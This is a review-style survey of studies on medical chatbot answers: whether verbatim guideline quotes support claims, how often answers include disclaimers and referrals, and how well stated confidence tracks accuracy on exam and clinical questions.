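### Quotes in place of links

Peng and Feng argue that showing support requires linking each claim to its evidence. One way to do this is to print the source's own words next to the claim. *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, Johns Hopkins University, 2026) tested how well 14 models could do this.

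They started with four US guidelines on heart disease prevention, high blood pressure, cholesterol and diabetes. An OpenAI model wrote 222 questions from 74 passages in these guidelines. For each passage, it wrote one question about a fact, one about a specific patient and one about how to discuss the subject with a patient.

A single model then chose the guideline sections relevant to each question, and all 14 models received the same sections, so differences in search ability could not give any of them an advantage. Each had to answer in two or three short sentences and follow every claim with a short passage copied word for word from the guideline. If the sections did not contain the answer, the model had to state that.

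This was close to the easiest version of the task, because every question had an answer in the guidelines and the selection step usually found the right section. A chatbot searching the open web for a patient has neither advantage.

Zhang and colleagues counted sentences that made at least one checkable claim, so one of these claim sentences can contain several facts. Each sentence went through three checks:

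- **Coverage:** a quote had to follow the sentence.
- **Accuracy of the quote:** software looked for the quoted words in the guideline section, allowing for differences in formatting and for omissions marked with an ellipsis.
- **Support:** a language model, deepseek-v4-flash, read the question, the sentence and its quotes, and decided whether the quotes supported all, some or none of the sentence, or contradicted it.

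Anthropic's claude-opus-5 wrote 658 claim sentences, of which 645 (98.0%) had a guideline quote that passed the accuracy check. The other 13 had no quote. The quotes fully supported 244 sentences (37.1% of all 658), partly supported 399 and did not support 2.

Zhang and colleagues checked whether the model had been given the missing evidence but had not quoted it. For each of the 345 partly supported sentences that added a detail missing from their quotes, they had deepseek-v4-flash search the supplied guideline sections for passages that would support the whole sentence. It found such passages for 316 sentences, and software confirmed that the passages were in the text. With those included, the supplied sections supported 560 of the 658 sentences, or 85.1%.

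| Model | Claim sentences | With a verified quote | Fully supported by the quotes | More recovered from the supplied text | Total supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-mini | 568 | 563 | 445 (78.3%) | 82 | 92.8% |
| gpt-5.4 | 536 | 527 | 405 (75.6%) | 92 | 92.7% |
| claude-opus-5 | 658 | 645 | 244 (37.1%) | 316 | 85.1% |
| claude-haiku-4.5 | 345 | 195 | 86 (24.9%) | 47 | 38.6% |

OpenAI's gpt-5.4 outscored claude-opus-5 by 38.5 percentage points on the quotes alone, but by only 7.6 points once the search had recovered the missing evidence. Most of the difference therefore came from what the models quoted. That is reassuring about claude-opus-5's answers, but readers who see only the quotes would have full evidence for about three in four of gpt-5.4's claim sentences and little more than one in three of claude-opus-5's.

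The smaller gpt-5-mini did slightly better than gpt-5.4, but the three weakest models overall were all lightweight, and their problems appeared at earlier checks. Only 69% of the quotes from claude-haiku-4.5 matched the guideline, and its answers sometimes ended with a summary that had no quotes. Another small model, gpt-4.1-mini, tended to put all its quotes at the end. Under the main scoring rule, a quote counted only for the nearest claim sentence before it, and 49.6% of gpt-4.1-mini's claim sentences had one. When each quote could count for claims up to five sentences back, the figure rose to 86.3%. The lower figure reflects a difficulty for readers, who have to work out which sentence each quote belongs to when five appear in a row.

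### What the quotes leave out

Zhang and colleagues sorted the shortfalls into four types. By far the most common was the unsupported addition, in which a sentence includes something its quote doesn't mention. In one answer, claude-opus-5 wrote that a woman should be told about taking 81 mg of aspirin a day from 12 weeks of pregnancy to lower her risk of preeclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure. The quote covered the drug, dose and purpose but not the starting week, so someone deciding when to start would have no evidence for that detail.

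Additions made up 347 of the 401 shortfalls among claude-opus-5's quoted sentences. The other 54 were overstatements, where the quote does address the point but makes a weaker or narrower claim:

| Type of overstatement | What the model does | claude-opus-5 | gpt-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength | Turns "may consider" into "should", or drops a hedge | 40 | 14 |
| Scope | Extends advice for one group of patients to everyone | 9 | 9 |
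| Cause | Presents an association as a cause | 5 | 1 |

Overstatements are much rarer, affecting about 8% of claude-opus-5's quoted sentences and 5% of gpt-5.4's, but they deserve more attention than their frequency alone would warrant. A longer quote can often support a detail the answer added, but it can't make "may consider" mean "should". The bare answer about sertraline made the same mistake when it dropped "usually" from the advice that paracetamol is a safer choice.

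Sentence length explains only about a sixth of the gap between claude-opus-5's low score on quoted sentences and gpt-5.4's score. Claude-opus-5 wrote longer sentences, which contain more to support. Just over half of its quoted sentences had at least 35 words, compared with 29% of gpt-5.4's. Long sentences did fare worse, but even among sentences under 25 words, the quotes fully supported 59.3% of claude-opus-5's and 81.0% of gpt-5.4's. If claude-opus-5 had written the same mix of lengths as gpt-5.4 and kept its own success rate at each length, its score would have risen from 37.8% to about 45%.

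The problem seems to be that claude-opus-5's quotes did not match the specific details in its sentences. The quotes were not too short, at about 285 characters per sentence, slightly more than gpt-5.4's 260.

### The effect of a stricter prompt

The instructions may have caused part of the problem. They asked for a short passage, which is hard to provide when a sentence contains four facts. Zhang and colleagues reran the test with one change, asking for a passage that "supports EVERY point the claim makes". The quotes became about a quarter longer, and the share of quoted sentences with full support rose for every model, by 11.3 percentage points on average.

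| Model | Fully supported, original prompt | Fully supported, stricter prompt |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-mini | 78.3% | 88.6% |
| gpt-5.4 | 75.6% | 88.2% |
| claude-opus-5 | 37.1% | 54.0% |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 13.2% | 8.3% |

These percentages are shares of all claim sentences, including those without a quote, which is why gpt-4.1-mini could get worse overall. Its quotes became more complete, but it attached them to fewer sentences.

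The gain for claude-opus-5 is probably a little smaller than it looks. The researchers ran the original test three times, and the run they used for comparison scored lowest, at 37.1%, against 43.4% and 43.2% for the others. Measured from the average of the three, the stricter prompt added about 13 points instead of 17. That is still a large gain from a few words of instruction, which a developer could adopt at once. Even with the stricter prompt, almost half of claude-opus-5's claim sentences lacked complete evidence, so the prompt's wording was only part of the problem.

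### How much depends on the judge

These percentages depend on what counts as full support, and reasonable judges differ on that. Two of the researchers labelled 70 sentences by hand without seeing deepseek-v4-flash's verdicts, and agreed with it on 91% and 89% of them. In every disagreement, the model's verdict was stricter. Of 30 sentences it rated partly supported, one researcher rated 4 fully supported and the other 5. If the same proportion applied to claude-opus-5, its score would rise from 37% to about 46%, still far below gpt-5.4's.

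Using other judges changed the scores and reversed the order of some closely scored models, but gpt-5.4 stayed far ahead of claude-opus-5. With gpt-5-mini as judge, most scores moved by only a few points. Grok-4.3 was harsher, giving full marks to 29.6% of claude-opus-5's quoted sentences and 64.1% of gpt-5.4's. A report that a model supports "75% of its claims" should therefore name the judge. A wide gap between two models that holds under several judges is more reliable than a score from one judge.

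Ma, Chu and Fuhr (2026), in *VERICITE*, used a different type of judge. Their system found summaries of research papers in PubMed and gave them to four models, which answered 500 biomedical questions from the BioASQ collection with citations in the text. A smaller model, DeBERTa-v3-large, then checked each cited sentence using natural language inference, which means deciding whether one text follows from another. According to Zhang and colleagues, only a minority of the cited claims passed.

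This test is demanding because a sentence may fail for combining two findings or adding a word of explanation, as well as for misrepresenting the paper. The result is consistent with the other studies' finding that many citations lack full support even with retrieval, but it is weaker evidence of how serious the gaps are.

The three systems also give their judges different amounts of text. SourceCheckup tests a single claim against whole web pages, VeriCite tests a sentence against cited summaries, and the Johns Hopkins study tests a sentence against a line or two of quotation. GPT-4o, with about 70% of its claims supported, is more fairly compared with the 85% that claude-opus-5 reached when the judge could search everything the model had received, although that test used easier questions and whole sentences rather than single claims. The 37% for claude-opus-5 therefore does not show that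 citation support collapsed between the two models.

### Unsupported claims that are true

None of these systems checks whether the medical advice is correct. Starting aspirin at 12 weeks may be what the guideline recommends, and the high recovery rate suggests that most such additions came from the supplied text. A reader who discarded every sentence without full support would lose a lot of sound advice. However, readers cannot check an unsupported claim on the spot, which matters most when the unsupported detail is a dose, a date or the patient group.

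A claim can also be supported by its source and still be false, because the source may be wrong or out of date. The four guidelines in the Johns Hopkins study overlap in subject, and their dates range from 2019 to 2026. A model could copy a cholesterol recommendation accurately from the 2019 guideline, pass all three checks and still give advice that the 2026 guideline has replaced.

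## How often answers carry disclaimers, referrals and hedges

Readers who get no sources, or don't open them, can judge an answer only by its wording. Two research teams counted cautious wording in medical answers from 2025 models, with seemingly contradictory results. One found that warnings had almost disappeared, while the other found them in nearly every answer.

### The fall in disclaimers

Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, collected 500 questions like those patients type into search engines, 100 in each of five areas. Between February and April 2025, they asked models released from 2022 to 2025 each question three times. They then checked the answers for disclaimers such as "I am an AI" or "I am not qualified to give medical advice". These appeared in 26.3% of answers from the 2022 model, 12.4%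 from the 2023 models, 7.5% from the 2024 models and 0.97% from the 2025 models.

The 26.3% for 2022 comes from a single model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. The later averages combine models from companies with very different disclaimer rates. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, one of nine models from 2024, included a disclaimer in 57.2% of its answers. The other eight averaged about 1.3%, assuming the 2024 average weights all nine equally.

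Comparing models from the same company is fairer. OpenAI's rate fell from 26.3% for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 16.5% for GPT-4, 14.7% for GPT-4 Turbo and zero for GPT-4.5. Google's fell from 57.2% for Gemini 1.5 Flash to 2.1% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. The rate therefore fell at two large developers, but the researchers' estimate of 8.1 percentage points a year is less exact than it looks because it comes from a line fitted to only four averages.

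The rate also depended heavily on the subject.

| Type of question | GPT-3.5 Turbo | All models, 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 80.7% | 12.6% |
| Symptoms and treatment | 27.3% | 14.1% |
| Emergencies | 13.7% | 4.8% |
| Test results | 9.6% | 5.2% |
| Medication safety and interactions | 0.3% | 2.5% |

About 61% of the disclaimers from GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest model, were in answers to mental health questions. For medication questions, such as one about sertraline and ibuprofen, its rate works out to one disclaimer per 300 answers, and the 2023 models gave none on these questions.

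Sharma and colleagues also asked models to interpret mammograms, chest X-rays and photographs of skin, and report that the share of answers with disclaimers fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. The 2025 figure is hard to reconcile with their results for individual models. Gemini 2.0 Flash alone gave disclaimers for 26.9% of mammograms, 68.8% of X-rays and 26.0% of skin images. Averaging its rates with those of the three other 2025 models, which were at or near zero, gives roughly 10%. The figures for written questions don't have this problem.

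### Referrals in almost every answer

Reis and colleagues (2026), in *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, started with 1,000 messages that patients had sent to doctors through online consultation sites. They kept the 227 from people who described undiagnosed symptoms, asked for advice and had not yet seen anyone in person. On 5 July 2025, they sent these to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which produced 908 answers.

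A doctor and a psychologist rated the urgency of 77 messages as low (online advice would do at first), 110 as intermediate and 40 as high. GPT-4o then graded each answer by the strongest cautious statement in it, on a scale from 1 (none) to 5 (advice to see a professional urgently). 97% of the answers included advice to see a professional, at least if the symptoms persisted or got worse.

GPT-4o was grading some of its own answers, so two doctors independently graded 240 of the 908 answers. Their agreement with GPT-4o was moderate to substantial, though they mostly agreed with each other a little more. The doctors chose "see someone if it gets worse" more often than GPT-4o did. This casts some doubt on how GPT-4o separated conditional referrals from plain ones, but the 97% figure includes both.

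All four models gave stronger advice for more urgent cases. Only 15 of the 308 answers to low-urgency messages told the patient to seek care urgently, and only 4 of the 160 answers to high-urgency messages gave no referral of any kind.

The models had very different thresholds for giving urgent advice. GPT-4o gave it in 23 answers, two of them to low-urgency messages, so at least 19 of the 40 high-urgency patients did not get it. Claude Sonnet 4 gave it in 87 answers, more than twice the number of high-urgency messages. The omissions in GPT-4o's answers could delay care for someone who needs it that day, while following Claude's advice could crowd emergency departments with people who could have waited.

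More recent figures for Google's AI Overviews are also high. Agnoli and colleagues found that 94.9% of Overviews for 413 emergency questions referred the reader to care with appropriate urgency, while about 21 did not.

Chatbots refer patients less reliably when the need for an examination is less obvious. *Patient-Facing AI Chatbot Treatment-Direction Advice in Orthodontic Health Communication* (2026) compared 40 answers from each chatbot about straightening teeth with an expert consensus. Researchers judged that failing to refer the patient for an examination or further assessment raised a safety concern in 16 of Copilot's answers, 15 of Gemini's, 5 of Claude's and 2 of ChatGPT's. The 97% referral rate for people with unexplained symptoms is therefore a poor guide to how often chatbots refer people who are choosing a treatment.

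### How both results can be right

Both 2025 studies tested Grok 3. Sharma and colleagues found no disclaimers in its answers, while Reis and colleagues found that 89% of its answers contained a plain or urgent referral. These results are compatible because one team measured disclaimers and the other measured referrals.

Sharma and colleagues deliberately excluded sentences such as "I suggest you consult your physician", since these don't describe the model's own limits. Reis and colleagues put disclaimers and referrals on one scale and recorded only the highest level in each answer. If an answer began with "I am not a doctor" and ended with "see your GP", they recorded only the referral. Their 97% figure therefore doesn't show how many of those answers also included a disclaimer.

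Applying both sets of rules to possible sentences about sertraline and ibuprofen makes the difference clear.

| The only cautious sentence in the answer | Sharma and colleagues | Reis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| "I am not a doctor." | Disclaimer | Level 2 |
| "See your GP if the stomach pain doesn't go away." | Not counted | Level 3 |
| "Make an appointment with your GP." | Not counted | Level 4 |
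| "Go to an emergency department now." | Not counted | Level 5 |
| "Together they probably raise the risk of bleeding, though studies conflict." | Not counted | Level 1 |

The questions differed too. The patients in the Berlin team's sample had symptoms that nobody had examined, so a referral was often the right advice. Sharma and colleagues included many questions about medicines and test results, which a model can sometimes answer fully without a referral.

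The last row of the table shows why neither study measures hedging. A model that correctly marked its one doubtful claim as uncertain would get the lowest grade from Reis and colleagues and no credit from Sharma and colleagues. Reis and colleagues also did not check whether the advice was accurate, so a model that wrote "Ibuprofen is completely safe with sertraline. See your GP" would reach level 4.

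### How HealthBench tests answers under uncertainty

HealthBench comes closer to measuring hedges because its criteria refer to the content of each conversation. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), which presents a similar Chinese benchmark, 262 doctors wrote 48,562 criteria for HealthBench's 5,000 conversations. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. GPT-4.1 checks which criteria an answer meets, and the score is the points earned divided by the total positive points available.

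One of HealthBench's seven themes is responding under uncertainty. *InfiMed-ORBIT* (2025) describes a case in which a user asks for a definitive statement about saffron tea for mild depression. An answer loses 10 points if it states that the tea works as well as other antidepressants. It gains 7 for discussing the trial evidence while acknowledging that the effects are uncertain, and 8 for explaining that the tea may support mood but is not enough treatment on its own. A disclaimer alone can't earn those points, because the answer has to identify which claim is doubtful and in what way.

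Other cases reward more general caution. Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, describe a user who demands the final cause of a headache and refuses to provide more information. The model earns 5 points for hedging appropriately and another 5 for answering and recommending professional advice. The theme therefore rewards both referrals and hedges, and a total score doesn't show which of the two a model is good at.

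Doctors also labelled many of the conversations by type of uncertainty, as Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, explain:

- **Reducible:** the user left something out or phrased the question ambiguously, so more information would help.
- **Irreducible only:** the medicine itself is unsettled.
- **None:** the question has a clear answer.

The first two labels correspond to doubt about the patient and doubt about the evidence, as in the sertraline example. The third label covers questions that call for a plain answer, so a model that hedges every answer would handle them badly.

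Borgohain and Mariathas used the labels to study when doctors disagree about whether an answer meets a criterion. Each case was one conversation, one answer and one criterion, graded by at least two doctors. The doctors disagreed in 13.2% of cases with no uncertainty, 13.4% of those with irreducible uncertainty and 28.0% of those with reducible uncertainty.

Surprisingly, unsettled medical evidence made no difference to how much doctors disagreed. They seem to agree on whether a model has acknowledged a gap in the evidence, even when they might disagree about how to fill it. They agree less about what a model should do when the patient has left out something important, perhaps because some doctors would ask first and others would give provisional advice. Scores for handling this reducible uncertainty are therefore less dependable, although the labels explained only about 3% of the variation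 in disagreement.

### The latest scores

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives scores for four versions of the benchmark. The Consensus version uses only criteria that several doctors agreed on, the Hard version contains 1,000 difficult conversations, and the Professional version covers clinicians' own uses of chatbots.

| Score out of 100, adjusted for length | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
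|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 56.5 | 57.0 | 58.3 |
| HealthBench Hard | 31.5 | 33.1 | 36.6 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 95.6 | 95.5 | 95.5 |
| HealthBench Professional | 51.8 | 60.5 | 64.7 |

Long answers have more chances to meet criteria, so OpenAI subtracts points from answers over 2,000 characters and adds points to shorter ones. Without this adjustment, GPT-6 Astra scores 56.9 on the main benchmark, slightly below GPT-5.5's 58.4.

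The card has no separate score for uncertainty, and the totals are a poor substitute because a model can gain a point either by hedging a weak claim or by listing one more warning symptom. The Consensus scores are too close together to separate the models, and OpenAI believes the main benchmark is approaching the limit of what it can measure in frontier models. The clearest progress is on Professional, which doesn't test how a chatbot talks to patients. In June 2026, OpenAI also reported that GPT-5.5 Instant, the model it gave to free users, had improved at explaining uncertainty, but it gave no figure for this.

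The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* lists other companies' Professional scores from when OpenAI introduced the benchmark: 47.0 for Claude Opus 4.7, 43.8 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 36.1 for Grok 4.2. Doctors with unlimited time and internet access scored 43.7. OpenAI deliberately filled the test with hard conversations, so these scores don't describe everyday performance.

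Agnoli and colleagues report the uncertainty theme separately for Google's AI Overviews in September 2026. On these questions, Overviews earned 47.1% of the points for accuracy and completeness, compared with 39.3% across all themes. But where doctors had named a specific inaccurate or harmful claim to avoid, 27.5% of the Overviews made such a claim, compared with 22.2% overall. The accuracy score counts hedging together with every other medical fact, so the 47.1% does not show how often Overviews hedged.

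### Overconfident wording and missing doubt

Researchers who rated the wording of answers more directly also found that the answers expressed too little doubt. In *Quality and Usability of Prostate Cancer Information Generated by Artificial Intelligence Chatbots*, Al-Khanaty, Santucci and colleagues (2026) put ten questions to five chatbots, including ChatGPT 5.2. Two urologists rated the answers with DISCERN and scored them lower on discussing uncertainty than on having clear aims or mentioning several treatments. This agrees with the confident tone that Tiller and colleagues found in answers to leading questions, although the questions here were ordinary ones.

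The orthodontic researchers counted overconfident wording only in answers that raised a safety concern. At least one coder found it in 19 of Gemini's 25 such answers, 3 of Claude's 8, 2 of ChatGPT's 6 and none of Copilot's 17. Those 17 made up 42.5% of all Copilot's answers, and a patient listening for overconfidence would have noticed nothing wrong with them, so tone is not a reliable guide to safety.

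A model can signal uncertainty about a diagnosis by listing several possibilities. Succi and colleagues tested 21 models on 29 written cases, according to Managed Healthcare Executive's *Overcoming the overconfidence problem* (2026). The models were often much better at naming the final diagnosis than at keeping a broad list of possible diagnoses while information was still missing. Patients usually write to a chatbot before they have had any tests, when a single confident diagnosis is least justified.

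Models can also drop a hedge when summarising a source, as claude-opus-5 and gpt-5.4 sometimes did in the Johns Hopkins test of guideline quotations. The text given to the models included the correct hedge, and the test counted when doubt was missing from particular claims, which is what readers most need to know about.

Counting cautious words would not show whether the caution was useful. Under the marking scheme in *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026), an answer whose only caution is a generic "please consult a doctor" scores 2 out of 5 for handling uncertainty, and one that names the specific source of the uncertainty scores at least 3. For a question about taking ibuprofen, "this depends on whether you have ever had a stomach ulcer" would score at least 3. The scheme is a proposal, and nobody has yet tested whether different raters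 would give the same marks.

### The dispute over disclaimers

Sharma and colleagues want developers to include disclaimers in every medical answer. They argue that as answers become more fluent and authoritative, people may mistake them for advice that a clinician has approved. They also argue that even a highly accurate model still needs a warning, because it is no substitute for professional care. *Large language models in nephrology*, a review of chatbots in kidney care, notes that some experts want a disclaimer on all AI advice to patients, at least in this early phase. Reis and colleagues would accept either a generic disclaimer or a referral as the minimum standard.

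The visibility of a warning also matters. Gregory's Guardian article *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews* criticised Google for playing down warnings that its medical summaries may be wrong. Google has said that Overviews tell people when it is important to seek expert advice or verify the information.

The objection to a standard disclaimer is that it applies equally to right and wrong answers. A company could give readers the same information once, in a notice beside the chat window. Sharma and colleagues would not have seen such a notice, because they tested the models through developer interfaces.

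Routine referrals have much the same problem. Three of the four models that Reis and colleagues tested gave most low-urgency patients a plain instruction to see a professional, so patients could learn little from it about how serious their symptoms were. Urgent advice was more informative because it appeared in only 5% of answers to low-urgency messages. Reis and colleagues also warn that conservative referrals could lead to overuse of health services, and OpenAI treats excessive caveats on harmless requests as a fault in its models.

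The old disclaimers were also a poor guide to danger. GPT-3.5 Turbo added them to four in five answers about mental health but almost none about drug interactions, where a wrong answer can cause internal bleeding. With medical images, disclaimers followed risk more closely. GPT-4 Turbo included one in 34% of its answers about mammograms overall and in 52% of those about mammograms in the category most suggestive of cancer. But a patient with one mammogram sees only one answer and can't compare these rates.

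Reis and colleagues cite conflicting evidence on whether disclaimers influence people. One study suggests that disclaimers have little effect on how people perceive AI-written content, while in another, people who heard a disclaimer were more likely to contact a health professional.

The two sides disagree less than it first appears. Sharma and colleagues want disclaimers to adapt to the seriousness of the question, the potential for harm and the chance of misunderstanding. Someone taking sertraline might be told, "I can't tell whether you have had an ulcer, and if you have, this combination is riskier for you." That would help the reader far more than "I am an AI", but the researchers' own search for standard phrases might well have missed it.

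## Whether stated confidence matches accuracy

Several teams have checked how well calibrated language models are on medical questions, mostly from exams, because exams come with an answer key.

### Three measures of confidence

Most of these studies report at least one of three scores.

- **Expected calibration error (ECE)** is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. Researchers sort answers into groups by confidence, usually ten groups running from 0–10% to 90–100%. They find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, ignore its sign, and weight it by the group's share of all answers. Zero is perfect.
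- **The Brier score** is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better, and a model that always states 50% scores 0.25.
- **AUROC**, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than a coin toss.

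Suppose a model answers 200 questions. It states 90% confidence in 100 answers, of which 70 are right, and 60% confidence in the other 100, of which 60 are right. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.20 in the first group and zero in the second. Each group holds half the answers, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.10.

For the Brier score, each right answer at 90% confidence adds (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01 and each wrong one adds 0.9² = 0.81, so confident errors raise the score much more than confident right answers do. The average over all 200 answers is 0.245. The AUROC is only 0.55, because the model was right almost as often at 60% confidence as at 90%.

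Two other imaginary models that also get 130 of the 200 questions right show how far the measures can diverge.

| Model (130 of 200 right) | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| The worked example | 0.10 | 0.245 | 0.55 |
| States 65% every time | 0 | 0.228 | 0.50 |
| States 99% when right and 90% when wrong | 0.31 | 0.284 | 1.00 |

The model that always states 65% has the best Brier score and the best ECE, even though its stated confidence doesn't help a reader tell which answers are wrong. The model that never goes below 90% is badly overconfident, but all its wrong answers are stated at 90%, so a reader who noticed this could discard the answers at that level and keep only right ones.

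A study of hospital data found two models similar to the 65% model. Gao, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models*, gave two open models, Mistral-7B and Llama3-70B, the vital signs and laboratory results of 660 patients at a US medical centre. They asked the models whether each patient had sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and recorded the probability each model gave to "Yes". Both models had an ECE of 0.07, slightly better than the 0.09 of a conventional classifier trained on the same records.

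But those probabilities all fell between 32% and 34%. Since 43% of the patients had sepsis, a fixed guess of about a third was not far off on average. For heart failure, which 11% had, the ECE rose to 0.21 for Mistral and 0.25 for Llama. The average AUROC across the tests was 0.499, so the probabilities did not distinguish patients who had a disease from those who didn't.

### Three ways to read a model's confidence

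An exam question might ask which painkiller is safest for someone on sertraline: (A) ibuprofen, (B) paracetamol, (C) naproxen or (D) aspirin. Researchers can measure a model's confidence in its answer in three ways.

- **Stated confidence:** the prompt asks for a percentage and the model writes, say, "B, 95%". It generates the number in the same way as the rest of its text.
- **Token probability:** a model writes in small pieces called tokens and calculates a probability for every possible next one. Software can record the probability it gave to "B", which might be 0.80.
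- **Agreement:** the researcher asks the same question ten times, with some randomness in the model's choice of words. If seven of the ten answers are B, its confidence is 70%.

A patient using a chatbot can see only its stated confidence, and usually has to ask for it. Token probabilities are available only through some developer interfaces, and measuring agreement between answers requires asking the same question many times.

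### Stated confidence against token probability

Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2025), in *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, compared stated confidence with token probability in nine models, which are now several generations old. In May and June 2024, they gave each model 2,522 questions from the US medical licensing exam, asked for an answer letter and a confidence from 0 to 100, and recorded the probability the model assigned to that letter.

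The models got between 56.5% and 89% of the questions right, but their typical stated confidence ranged from 90 to 100. GPT-3.5 stated more than 98% confidence for 95% of its right answers and 91% of its wrong ones. Token probabilities were also too high, but they separated right answers from wrong ones much better.

| Model | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, token probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.70 | 0.87 |
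| GPT-4 | 0.61 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3.1-70b | 0.58 | 0.84 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| Phi-3-Mini | 0.51 | 0.71 |

Bentegeac and colleagues then found the cut-off that best separated each model's right answers from its wrong ones. When they used GPT-4o's token probability, 98% of the answers above the cut-off were right, compared with 66% of those below it. With stated confidence, the figures were 95% and 79%. They chose the cut-offs using the same questions, which makes both measures look better than they are.

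Little of this difference shows in GPT-4o's Brier scores, which were 0.10 for stated confidence and 0.09 for token probability. GPT-4o was right 89% of the time, so it would also have scored about 0.10 if it had stated 89% confidence for every answer. A good Brier score from an accurate model is therefore weak evidence that its confidence helps distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

Bentegeac and colleagues suggest that the numbers may be inflated because people exaggerate in the training text, for example by writing that they are "100% sure". Preference training may also contribute.

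Token probability is becoming harder to use. Bentegeac and colleagues had to leave out Claude and Gemini because their developer interfaces did not provide it, and later teams could not get it for GPT-5 and got only incomplete data for GPT-6 Sol. It is also better suited to single-letter answers than to full sentences, where the probabilities reflect the choice of wording as well as the choice of fact. For example, the probability may be split between opening with "Paracetamol" and opening with "The safest option", even if the model would recommend paracetamol either way.

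### Agreement among repeated answers

In a *JAMIA* study, Savage and colleagues compared all three readings on open-ended questions about diagnosis and treatment. *Mind the Gap* (Testoni and Calixto, 2026) reports that agreement among repeated answers did best at both separation and calibration, although its calibration was still imperfect. The models Savage and colleagues tested are out of date.

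Testoni and Calixto ran a larger comparison with ten open models and 1,810 exam questions. The models wrote out their answers, so token probability was averaged over whole sentences. They also asked each question ten times with the options shuffled and measured how much the chosen options varied. For the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-70B, this variation had an AUROC of 0.84 and an ECE of 0.05 on questions from common specialties, compared with 0.66 and 0.17 for average token probability. Token probability therefore works less well on longer answers than on single letters.

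The advantage of agreement is less consistent in newer commercial models. *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases* (Han, Shin and colleagues, June 2026) tested four models on 94 multiple-choice cases with medical images, giving each model every case 20 times.

| Model | First answers right | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, agreement |
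|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74% | 0.53 | 0.79 |
| GPT-5 | 67% | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 49% | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 0.60 | 0.58 |

With so few cases, only the difference for Gemini 3 Pro is clear. Its stated confidence gave almost no warning of wrong answers, but its answers varied more when it was wrong. For the other three models, 20 attempts were little or no better than asking once for a percentage.

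Agreement between a model's repeated answers can also produce overconfidence. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* reports that OpenAI's o1, Gemini and DeepSeek models gave consistent but often wrong answers to clinical problems. A model that has learned a false fact may repeat it 20 times out of 20, so checking for agreement can reveal an error only when the answers vary.

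### Variation by specialty and question type

An average over a whole exam can hide large differences between subjects. Testoni and Calixto divided their questions into 11 specialties and six types, such as diagnosis, treatment and definitions. In an additional test of OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 answered 89% of cardiology questions and 90% of gastroenterology questions correctly. The spread of its repeated answers detected errors with an AUROC of 0.90 in cardiology but only 0.75 in gastroenterology. Each specialty had 145 questions, and GPT-4.1 got only about 15 wrong in each of these two, so part of the difference may be chance.

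Results were far worse in speech and language pathology. GPT-4.1 answered 31% of those questions correctly, where guessing would give 25%, and its AUROC was 0.50. All the other models did about as badly, so some of the questions or their answer key may be faulty.

The most accurate model often did not have the most useful confidence. In paediatrics, DeepSeek-R1-70B was right more often than Llama-3.1-70B (89% to 85%) but had worse calibration. Llama-3.2-3B answered only 51% of obstetrics and gynaecology questions correctly, but its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better than that of any larger model in the comparison.

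Questions about procedures and operations were among the hardest. On these questions, OpenBioLLM-70B, a model trained on medical text, had the highest accuracy, at 71.5% (compared with 87% on definitions), but the worst calibration and separation. A hospital that chose a model by its overall score could therefore get poor warnings on the kind of question it cares about.

### When the right answer is missing

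In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) used 500 questions from Indian medical entrance exams. They asked each question twice, first unchanged and then with the right option replaced by "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer".

| Model | Accuracy, original | Stated confidence, original | Chose "insufficient information" | Stated confidence, option removed | Wrong with over 80% confidence, option removed |
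|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 82.8% | 81% | 19.2% | 69% | 18.6% |
| GPT-4o | 78.4% | 91% | 38.2% | 86% | 42.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 70.6% | 90% | 36.8% | 87% | 42.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 49.8% | 99% | 23.8% | 100% | 76.0% |

GPT-5 abstained half as often as GPT-4o, but its confidence fell much further, so it made fewer than half as many confident errors. A study that counted only abstentions would rank GPT-4o as the safer model, even though GPT-5's percentages would better warn readers who could see them. GPT-5's rate of confident errors was still more than five times its 3.4% rate on the original questions.

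The test is somewhat unfair. Removing an option does not remove any information about the patient, so "insufficient information" was not strictly true. A model that could identify the missing answer might reasonably have picked the closest option left. "None of the above" would have been a fairer option to offer.

The team also added warnings to the original questions. The strongest warning said that the information might not be enough for a definite diagnosis. GPT-5's stated confidence fell only from 81% to 80%, and the other models' fell by at most about four points. Since the questions had not changed, a large drop would not necessarily have been an improvement.

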